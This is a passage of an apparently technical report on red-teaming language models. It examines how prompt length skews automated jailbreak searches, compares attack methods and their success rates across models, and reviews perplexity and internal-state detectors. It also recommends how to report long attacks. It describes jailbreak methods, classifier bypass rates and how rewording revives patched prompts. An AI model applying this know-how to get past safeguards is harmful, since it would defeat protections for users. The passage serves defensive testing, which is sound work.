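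In the first study, requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. These prompts weren't unusually long. Late in training, the successful ones averaged 383 characters, compared with 370 for prompts that asked for the content in another format and 397 for the other strategies. Their share of successes rose to between 62% and 70% among short, medium and long prompts alike. These results suggest that a framing can crowd out others without any advantage from length, although the strategy labels aren't independent evidence because they came from the same embedding model as the diversity measure.

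### What applies to evolutionary search

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, whereas an evolutionary search normally changes only the prompts, not the model that rewrites them. The growth figures are therefore weak evidence about evolved prompts, because they describe what one model learned to write. The prompts grew even though Tava had adjusted the training to remove a known bias towards long outputs. The effect of the learning rate also has no direct equivalent in evolution.

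Successful prompts were less varied than the full set they came from, and this is the result most likely to carry over. It held in all 72 attacker updates of the first study. In the new runs, the average distance between successful prompts for a request was 0.70 to 0.93 times the average distance between all prompts for that request. A search that builds each generation from the successful prompts therefore starts each time from a narrower set.

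If the losses simply compounded, 24 rounds at a ratio of 0.8 would leave less than 1% of the original spread. The attackers kept between 52% and 71%, so new variation replaced most of what selection removed. An evolutionary search depends on the same balance between selection and new variation. Its population will probably narrow faster if its operators make only slight changes, because slight changes restore less variety.

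A small advantage was enough for one pattern to take over. Late in the run that used the original procedure, between 83% and 88% of the training prompts began with the same four words. Tava found that prompts with this opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other openings. The attacker had largely stopped producing prompts that still worked about half the time. An evolutionary search that keeps only its top few candidates could also lose such prompts, and its final population would then be a poor guide to what else works.

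A comparison of wording would have missed this. Prompts for the same request shared few three-word sequences from the start, and Tava's measure of that overlap barely changed as the meanings converged. Dang and colleagues measure the diversity of their prompts by overlap in single words, which could also miss convergence in meaning.

The two studies share an author, an attacker, a target, a judge and an embedding model, and the second reanalyses the runs of the first, so they are not independent replications. Bullwinkel and colleagues had earlier reported a loss of diversity in similar training, which gives the main finding some outside support.

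### Different attacks make different models look weak

If length skews the search, the models that appear vulnerable should differ between methods with long prompts and methods with short ones. The table uses data from Mura and colleagues to show the share of 159 requests on which each method succeeded against six of their 13 target models. AutoDAN and SAA use long prompts, while GCG and the word-swapping method use short ones.

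| Target | AutoDAN | SAA | GCG | Word swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94.3% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 94.3% | 40.3% | 54.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 12.6% | 81.8% | 25.2% | 61.6% |
| R2D2 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.6% | 91.2% | 1.9% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% |

AutoDAN beats word swapping on Mistral-7B but loses to it on R2D2 and gpt-oss-20B. Both methods rank those three models in the same order, but they rank Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini in opposite orders. AutoDAN makes Qwen look far weaker than Phi, while word swapping makes Phi look slightly weaker than Qwen.

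Such reversals are the exception, and across all 13 targets the two methods rank the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. The more serious problem is that AutoDAN never succeeded against five of the targets, while word swapping succeeded on between 5.7% and 33.3% of requests against the same five. A tester who used only AutoDAN would have reported no weaknesses in those five models.

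These differences suggest that the choice of attack skews the results, but they don't show that length is responsible. AutoDAN and SAA both use long prompts, yet AutoDAN succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Llama-3-8B and SAA on 91.2%. GCG's prompts are short, but Qwen is weaker than Phi against both GCG and AutoDAN. The methods also start from different texts, have different budgets and use different information about the target. Word swapping, for example, requires access to the target's internal representations, which an outside attacker wouldn't have.

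Another reversal seems to have little to do with length. In a comparison reported by Dang and colleagues, GCG's short prompts succeeded on 61.7% of requests against Baichuan 2 and 46.0% against Orca 2, while AutoDAN's long prompts succeeded on 53.3% and 71.0%. Bare requests, the shortest prompts of all, succeeded on 18.2% and 29.0%, so Orca 2 was the more vulnerable model, as it was with AutoDAN. The garbled text that GCG adds is a more likely reason for the disagreement between GCG and AutoDAN.

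Success rates also don't show whether two methods find the same weaknesses. Against Phi-3-mini, AutoDAN succeeded on 20 requests and word swapping on 98. The 98 could include all of the 20 or none of them. A tester needs the results for each request, and preferably for each kind of failure, to know how much the two sets overlap.

### ToxSearch's operators and transfer results

Comparing operators within a single search removes many of these differences. Shelar and Desell did this in ToxSearch, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the rewriting model and the target. They ran the search ten times, each for 50 generations and starting from the same 100 questions. They counted a prompt as top-tier if its answer's toxicity score was at least 70% of the highest so far. The table covers six of the 12 operators.

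| Operator | Unusable output | Top-tier share of all output | Top-tier share of usable new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a prompt after seeing the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Replace a word with its antonym | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Blank out a word and fill the gap | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Change the style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
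| Join similar sentences from two prompts | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word changes are the best use of a fixed budget. The operator that sees the ten best prompts produced a larger share of top-tier prompts, even with its unusable output included. They rate it lower partly because its prompts scored 0.18 below their parents on average, versus 0.06 for the word replacements. But they compared its prompts with the best of the ten, while they compared the other operators' prompts with ordinary parents, which makes its average look worse. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only one pair of operators differed significantly in top-tier share, so the ranking is tentative.

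Replacing words hardly changes a prompt's length, while changing the style tripled the length of the published example. Yet word replacement produced top-tier prompts more than twice as often as style changes did. At least in this search, finding toxic answers didn't require longer prompts. This evidence is indirect, though, because it doesn't include the prompts' lengths.

They also tested whether the prompts worked on other models by trying 437 different top-tier prompts from all the runs once each on six models. The average toxicity score was 0.342 on the original target and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, a drop of 30% to 54%. Some of that drop probably reflects lucky scores on the original model, and retesting the prompts there would show how much.

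Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest average and one of the two small Llama 3.2 models had the lowest, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that transfer is strongest within the Llama family. The two small Llama models refused 26% and 44% of the prompts, while the four models from other families refused about 1% or less. Because weaknesses vary this much between models, a test for length bias has to keep the target model the same. Comparing the saved prompts could also show whether long ones lose more of their effect on other models than short ones do.

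### Species and archives

ToxSearch also provides a direct example of crowding out. Its early versions used a fixed-size population, which quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. Shelar and Desell replaced it with a population that can grow and that keeps prompts according to how their scores compare with the best so far. Several topics can then survive together, because there is no fixed number of places for near-duplicates on one topic to fill.

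A later version explicitly protects variety by grouping similar prompts into species. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search*, Shelar and Desell measure the distance between prompts by giving 70% of the weight to the prompt's meaning and 30% to the pattern of toxicity scores for the answer. Each species can hold up to 25 prompts, and a reserve holds prompts that don't fit any species. If a species makes no progress for seven generations, the program keeps its prompts but stops producing new ones from them.

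Across five runs, the search with species reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 without them, and it covered more topics. Typical scores hardly changed, with 95% of prompts below about 0.30 in both versions. Protecting weaker lines of descent didn't reduce the best result in these runs, and may have helped the search reach it. However, five runs with one target and one toxicity scorer are limited evidence. In Shelar and Desell's other study of species, the best prompts still became less varied over time.

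Neither species nor archives guarantee a mix of lengths. The species distance doesn't include length, and the safety archives of Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. sort prompts by risk category and attack style, so every cell could hold a 500-token prompt. Adding a length axis to the archive would let a short prompt stay in its own cell even when a longer one scores higher.

Adding length as an axis would take almost no extra computation. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that queries to the target and the judge take most of the computation and that maintaining the archive adds little. But the new axis would spread the same number of tests over more cells. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 steps allow an average of 20 attempts for each of its 100 cells. Four length bands would make 400 cells, with an average of five attempts each. A tester who mainly wants to study length could drop attack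 style and use ten risk categories by four length bands, which gives an average of 50 attempts per cell.

The search also needs operators that shorten and lengthen prompts on request, so that it can reach every length band. Otherwise the short cells may stay empty because the rewriting model never produces short prompts. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) describes a similar approach for a 625-cell archive, in which half of all mutations deliberately move a prompt along one of the two axes. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* plots each method's archive and leaves a cell blank where the method produced no prompt. The same plot for length would let a tester distinguish prompts that the target resisted from prompts that the search never tried.

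### Running the same search under several caps

The most decisive test is to run the same search with different length caps and compare the kinds of failure it finds. The target, judge, operators and seeds should stay the same, so every seed has to fit under the lowest cap. The caps might be 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens, with a fourth version limited only by the target's maximum input. The rewriting model's instructions should state the cap, since the search would otherwise waste many attempts on prompts that are too long. Each version needs several runs, because even two searches with the same settings won't find exactly the same failures.

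The tester should compare the versions twice, once with an equal number of queries and once with an equal number of tokens. With equal queries, each version has the same number of chances, so any difference comes from the prompts themselves. With equal tokens, the low-cap versions can test more prompts. If they find additional failures only with equal tokens, long prompts had used up the token budget before those failures could be found.

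Before the runs, the tester has to decide what counts as a class of failure. For the cooking assistant, using cups for flour and using cups for milk might be one class, and using ounces another. People or a model should assign each failure to a class based on the request and the answer, without seeing how long the prompt was. If they went by the prompt's wording, they would put a long story and a short question that expose the same weakness in different classes. The tester should also confirm each class on fresh answers.

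Suppose the uncapped search finds 40 classes of weakness and the search capped at 100 tokens finds 30, with 12 classes found by both. Together they find $40 + 30 - 12 = 58$ classes. The capped search misses 28 of the 58, or 48%, and the uncapped search misses 18, or 31%. Reporting only the uncapped search would leave out those 18 classes, even if it had the higher success rate.

A small overlap can arise by chance, even if length has no effect. If there were 100 classes in all, every class was equally easy to find and the two searches found them independently, the expected overlap would be $40 \times 30 / 100 = 12$, the same as in the example. The tester therefore also needs to measure the overlap between two runs with the same cap. Under the same assumptions, two uncapped runs that each found 40 classes would share about 16. If the real uncapped runs share about that many, chance can explain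 the difference between the caps. If they share 35, the cap almost certainly changed what the search found.

When the difference is larger than chance would produce, the missing classes can help identify its cause. If the uncapped search finds the missing short-prompt failures once its archive has a length axis, either long prompts had been crowding out short ones or the search had never tried short ones. The tester can distinguish these by checking the log for short prompts that entered the population and were later replaced. For classes that only the uncapped search finds, the tester can use delta debugging to shorten the prompts. If a minimal form fits under 100 tokens, the failure didn't need a long input and the capped search missed it. If repeated attempts at shortening all destroy the effect, the failure may depend on length, and a tester who capped every search would have missed it.

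## Judging how realistic a long attack is as a threat

When a search exposes a weakness with a 900-token prompt, a developer may object that no real user would write anything that long. Whether the objection holds depends on who the attacker is, what they can send, how often they can try, and whether they can copy someone else's finished prompt.

### What different attackers can send

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2025) sorts attackers by the part of a system they can reach. Anyone can type into a public application. People with programming skills can call the model through its API, the interface for other software, which lets them automate their attempts and adjust settings such as randomness. Some attackers alter material the model reads, such as a web page, instead of prompting it directly. A few can change the model's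 internals or its training data, and prompt length hardly matters to them.

Suppose the cooking assistant is open to the public and looks up recipes online. A customer who wants cups can paste a long text into the chat box, but will probably give up after a few tries. A programmer can send thousands of prompts overnight. A food blogger can plant text on a recipe page that the assistant reads, but has less space and may never learn whether it worked. A 900-token prompt is therefore a realistic threat from the customer and the programmer, but less likely from the blogger.

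### Finding a prompt and reusing it

Verma and colleagues also separate planning an attack, which may include a resource-intensive search for a prompt, from executing it by sending the prompt. They classify each attack by the highest level of access that either phase requires. This is accurate for the person who runs the search but overstates the access needed by someone who copies the resulting prompt. For example, running GCG requires access to the target's gradients, but anyone with a chat box can paste in a finished GCG prompt.

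Searching for a prompt also takes far more tokens than using it. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) counts all the tokens used by the attacker model, the target and the judge, including hidden reasoning tokens that appear only in the provider's usage statistics. Suppose a search for a cooking prompt tests 1,000 candidates and uses 5,000 tokens on each. The search uses 5 million tokens, while sending the finished 900-token prompt and receiving a 500-token answer uses 1,400. If 1,000 people copy the prompt, the search averages 5,000 tokens per person.

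Copying a prompt is most useful when the prompt also works for other requests. Anyone can put a new question into a GPTFuzzer template, but someone who copies a PAIR prompt may have to search for another prompt if their request is different.

Some attacks found by automated search can be reused across many requests. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran such a search against the company's safety classifiers (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). One run produced 135 texts to place before a question. When the researchers drew one at random for each of 25 harmful requests, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending on the Claude model.

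Ordinary users also spread jailbreaks by copying them. For *Do Anything Now*, researchers collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. On average, large families of similar prompts passed through 24 accounts and lasted 208 days, while small families passed through two accounts and lasted 42 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt a prompt once it proves effective. The figures exclude people who used a prompt without posting one.

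### How long are the attacks that people write?

The jailbreaks in that collection averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of the other prompts. People had also chosen to share those other prompts, many of which were role-play instructions, so the ratio doesn't compare jailbreaks with everyday questions. Average length ranged from 328 to 1,122 tokens across the 11 largest jailbreak families. AutoDAN's averages of 622 to 1,531 tokens overlap with this range, so most of its prompts are not unusually long compared with handwritten jailbreaks.

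The shared jailbreaks also grew longer from month to month, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. People may have added text to get around new safeguards. But the mix of sources also changed. From September, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, and two large families that appeared on only one such site averaged 588 and 1,050 tokens. Tracking length within each family would show whether individual prompts grew.

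Among 55 jailbreaks tested on ChatGPT, longer prompts were not clearly more effective. The correlation between length and success rate was 0.156, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

More recent attacks can be longer still. Zhu and colleagues studied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The jailbreaks added a median of between 1,297 and 2,226 tokens to a question on four sets of biology and science questions, and 15,837 on a fifth set with very long questions. But 19 of the 28 use ciphers, which can turn each letter into several tokens, so these medians are a poor guide to the length of attacks in ordinary prose.

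*Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes another recent collection with both very long and very short prompts. Those in the longest category, which the paper calls autogenerated attacks, have 864 to 1,964 tokens, while those in the shortest typically have 19 to 38. Long attacks are therefore realistic in the sense that people write and share them. But because very short attacks also exist, a tester still has to ask whether a particular weakness needs a long one.

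### What happened when a contest rewarded short prompts

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Contestants had to make one of three models print a set phrase or reveal a secret key, despite instructions to do something else. The organisers gave shorter prompts a higher score because they had noticed that successful prompts were often very long, and that others had proposed limiting input length as a defence.

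For a successful prompt of $|p|$ tokens on a challenge of difficulty $d$, the published formula gives a score of

$$d \times (100{,}000 - |p|),$$

doubled if the target was ChatGPT. The worked example in the same paper uses 10,000 instead of 100,000, and the difference matters. Cutting a prompt from 4,000 tokens to 227 raises the score by 63% with the smaller constant but by only 4% with the larger one. Under either version, a 4,000-token success on ChatGPT beats the shortest possible success on another model at the same difficulty. The contest therefore rewarded success against ChatGPT first and brevity second.

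Average prompt length on the practice site rose during the contest and then fell before the deadline. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the rise to a trick that used thousands of extra tokens to leave ChatGPT little room to answer, and the fall to contestants shortening their prompts for a better score. The trick depended on the length of the added text, which had no useful meaning.

The winning team's first solution to the hardest challenge that anyone solved relied on this trick and had more than 4,000 tokens. The team then found a different approach that needed about 950 tokens, cut it to about 500 by hand, and used a program to reach 227. Deleting text from the first solution might never have led to the last one, because the two worked differently. The length of an attack's minimal form is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible attack.

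A short prompt can take more work to find than a long one, even though both are easy to copy. The second-placed team's first entries against FLAN-T5-XXL, a model that contestants found easy to fool, had only 3 to 36 tokens. By the end of the contest, the team had sent that model about 22,000 prompts.

The prompt lengths from the contest probably don't apply to attacks that seek detailed harmful answers, since getting a model to print a fixed phrase is a much simpler task. A later edition, which Learn Prompting ran with OpenAI, tested such attacks. It offered $20,000 of a $50,000 prize fund for jailbreaks that used the fewest tokens to obtain dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons. Its results would be a better guide to how short a serious attack can be.

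### When length is a practical obstacle

The table compares a 60-token prompt with a 900-token one. It assumes that a token is four characters or three quarters of a word, that people type 40 words a minute and speak 150, and that input tokens cost $5 per million.

| | 60 tokens | 900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 240 | 3,600 |
| Time to type | 1 minute | 17 minutes |
| Time to read aloud | 18 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
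| Input cost of one attempt | 0.03 cents | 0.45 cents |
| Input cost of 10,000 attempts | $3 | $45 |

The time it takes to type a long prompt matters only to an attacker who can't paste it. Token charges are trivial for a single attempt. They add up in a large search, or when an agent rereads the prompt at every step, but even then they are unlikely to stop a determined attacker. An attacker with a flat-rate subscription may pay nothing extra.

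Space is a more serious limit. A 4,000-character chat box fits either prompt, but a 500-character comment field fits only the short one. A voice assistant might cut off a speaker long before the end of the long one. On a web page or in a tool result, the prompt sits among other text, and the assistant may read only an extract, which could contain just half of a 900-token prompt.

In a private chat, nobody else needs to see the prompt before the model does. On a public page, such as a recipe, the site's owner, a moderator or a reader may notice several unrelated paragraphs. A sixty-token attack is easier to overlook, although its wording may still look odd.

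Length may also reduce the value of a successful attack. Zhu and colleagues applied their 28 jailbreaks to harmless test questions and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.72 among the nine that didn't use ciphers. The longer attacks also tended to be more complicated, so length itself may not have caused the loss.

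Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. In a preliminary test on research tasks with many steps, nine of the jailbreaks lowered the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so complicated attacks may continue to impair performance on longer tasks. A long prompt won't necessarily produce a useless answer, and a tester can check by asking the target harmless questions with and without the added text.

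### Does length make an attack easier to detect?

A system that flags long inputs could also flag ordinary ones, because those are often long now too. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It found that a prompt and its answer together averaged less than 2,000 tokens near the end of 2023 and more than 5,400 two years later. Programming prompts averaged three to four times the length of general ones. A 900-token prompt would not stand out in this traffic, though it might in an application where most people ask one-line questions.

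Even where attacks are longer than most prompts, length is a poor signal of an attack because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a length rule flags 80% of attacks and 30% of ordinary prompts, fewer than three of every 1,000 flagged prompts are attacks. A judge's verdicts are unreliable for the same reason when successful attacks are rare.

Perplexity filters look for unusual text instead. A language model assigns a probability $p_t$ to each of the $T$ tokens in a text, and perplexity is

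$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

Whether the filter flags a prompt depends on the span of tokens it averages over. Suppose a 600-token prompt is ordinary prose with $-\log p_t = 3$ throughout, except for ten strange tokens with a value of 8. Its overall perplexity is 21.8, barely above the 20.1 it would have without the strange tokens. The ten tokens alone have a perplexity of 2,981. In a 30-token prompt, the same ten tokens would raise the overall perplexity to 106.

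Mura and colleagues therefore built a filter that slides a ten-token window along the prompt and scores the prompt by the highest perplexity in any window. They set the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The filter cut AutoDAN's success rate to zero on all 13 targets, even though AutoDAN had seemed hard to detect because its fluent text has a low average perplexity. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate fell from 66.0% to 18.9% and TAP's from 70.0% to 14.5%, while that of word swapping fell only from 74.8% to 66.7%.

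Mura and colleagues attribute the drop for PAIR and TAP to local spikes of perplexity in wordy prompts. But a long text also contains more windows, so at least one is more likely to cross the threshold. If each window in a harmless text had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it, a 30-token text would cause a false alarm 0.2% of the time and a 600-token text 5.7% of the time. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, if the 600 harmless prompts were mostly short, the filter could flag ordinary long inputs much more often than 0.5% of the time. A fair comparison would use harmless prompts as long as the attacks.

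Some detectors use the model's internal state instead of the text. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tests one that tracks this state across the whole input. Depending on the model, it caught 106 to 310 of 900 jailbreaks that a detector reading only the last token had missed. Its score was only partly related to length, with correlations from −0.03 to 0.29 for jailbreaks and from 0.30 to 0.48 for XSTest, a set of prompts for testing needless refusals. Because the correlation was higher on XSTest for all three models, a tester should check whether such a detector raises more false alarms on long harmless inputs.

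### Other models, rewording and updates

A prompt that works on only one version of one model is a smaller threat than one that also works on other versions and models. The evolved prompts in ToxSearch scored much lower on other models. When Schulhoff and colleagues reran prompts from HackAPrompt, those that had worked on GPT-3 did better against GPT-4 than those that had worked on ChatGPT. The ChatGPT prompts did poorly even against a newer version of ChatGPT.

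Updates can disable many known prompts at once. *Do Anything Now* tested the 55 jailbreaks from the large families on two versions of ChatGPT. They got forbidden answers 67.1% of the time from the June 2023 version, but only 10.3% from the November version. The November version refused even when the researchers combined the failed jailbreaks with a harmless sum such as 1 + 1. This suggests OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

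Randomly changing 10% of the words restored some of the lost success, raising the average success rate from 10.3% to 27.9% and the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. A tester who declares a weakness fixed because the original text no longer works could therefore be wrong.

It is unclear whether long prompts survive rewording better than short ones. They might, because a long prompt can contain several passages that do the same job, so it could still work if rewording damages one of them. In a minimal form, every remaining part is necessary. Text that doesn't raise the success rate on the original target could therefore still be useful to an attacker. Rewording a long prompt and its minimal form in the same way, then retesting both, would show whether the long one holds up better.

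Success also varies when the model and the prompt stay the same. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 contest prompts that work only some of the time. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks and sent each one 50 times to an application that also ran on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, but some succeeded much more often.

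An average over single attempts hides this difference. Suppose each prompt in a set of ten cooking prompts works 20% of the time, while in another set of ten, two always work and eight never do. Both sets average 20%, but someone who copies one of the two reliable prompts will succeed on the first try. Unreliable prompts can still be a threat if the attacker can repeat them. A prompt that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

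### What to report about a long attack

A developer needs to know which attackers could use a prompt and whether a shorter version would do the same damage. The table sets out a reporting standard and applies it to an invented finding, a 900-token prompt that makes the cooking assistant use cups. Each success rate is the share of 50 fresh answers that use cups.

| Item | What to report | Invented finding |
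|---|---|---|
| Length budgets | Success rate of the best prompt under each cap | 78% at 100 tokens, 80% at 300, 84% at 1,000 |
| Minimal form | Its length and success rate | 60 tokens, 78% |
| Seed length | Length before the search began | 550 tokens |
| Search effort | Queries to the target, and total tokens for all models | 4,000 queries to find it and 600 to shorten it; 14 million tokens |
| Repeat success | Results for the same text and for rewordings, with the model version and date | Long version: 84%, or 72% reworded. Short version: 78%, or 44% reworded |
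| Delivery channel | Where each version fits, and its success rate there | Both fit the chat box. Only the short version fits a recipe comment, where it works 30% of the time |

The tester should run a separate search under each length cap, since shortening one long prompt may miss a different short prompt that works. If the tester has only shortened a long prompt, the report should say so. It should also state whether the minimal form includes the request, as it does in this example.

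In the invented case, the report should describe the finding as a 60-token weakness that the search happened to reach through a 900-token prompt. With 50 answers each, the difference between 84% and 78% could easily be due to chance. Most of the length came from the seed, which accounts for 550 of the 900 tokens. A 500-token input limit would block the long version but leave the weakness in place.

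The customer, the programmer and anyone who can post a recipe comment could all use the short version. It is less reliable in comments, where it succeeds 30% of the time, but a comment can affect every user whose assistant reads it. Because the search took 4,000 queries, a customer probably wouldn't find this prompt by hand, but could copy it once someone published it.

The long version still belongs in the report because it survived rewording much better (72% versus 44%), and the difference is unlikely to be chance. A developer who trains the assistant against the attack should include both versions, then test the assistant on new wordings of each.

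If the minimal form had been 850 tokens instead of 60, and searches under the lower caps had found nothing, the comment field would probably be safe from this attack. The chat box would still be vulnerable, because a customer can paste 850 tokens as easily as 60.
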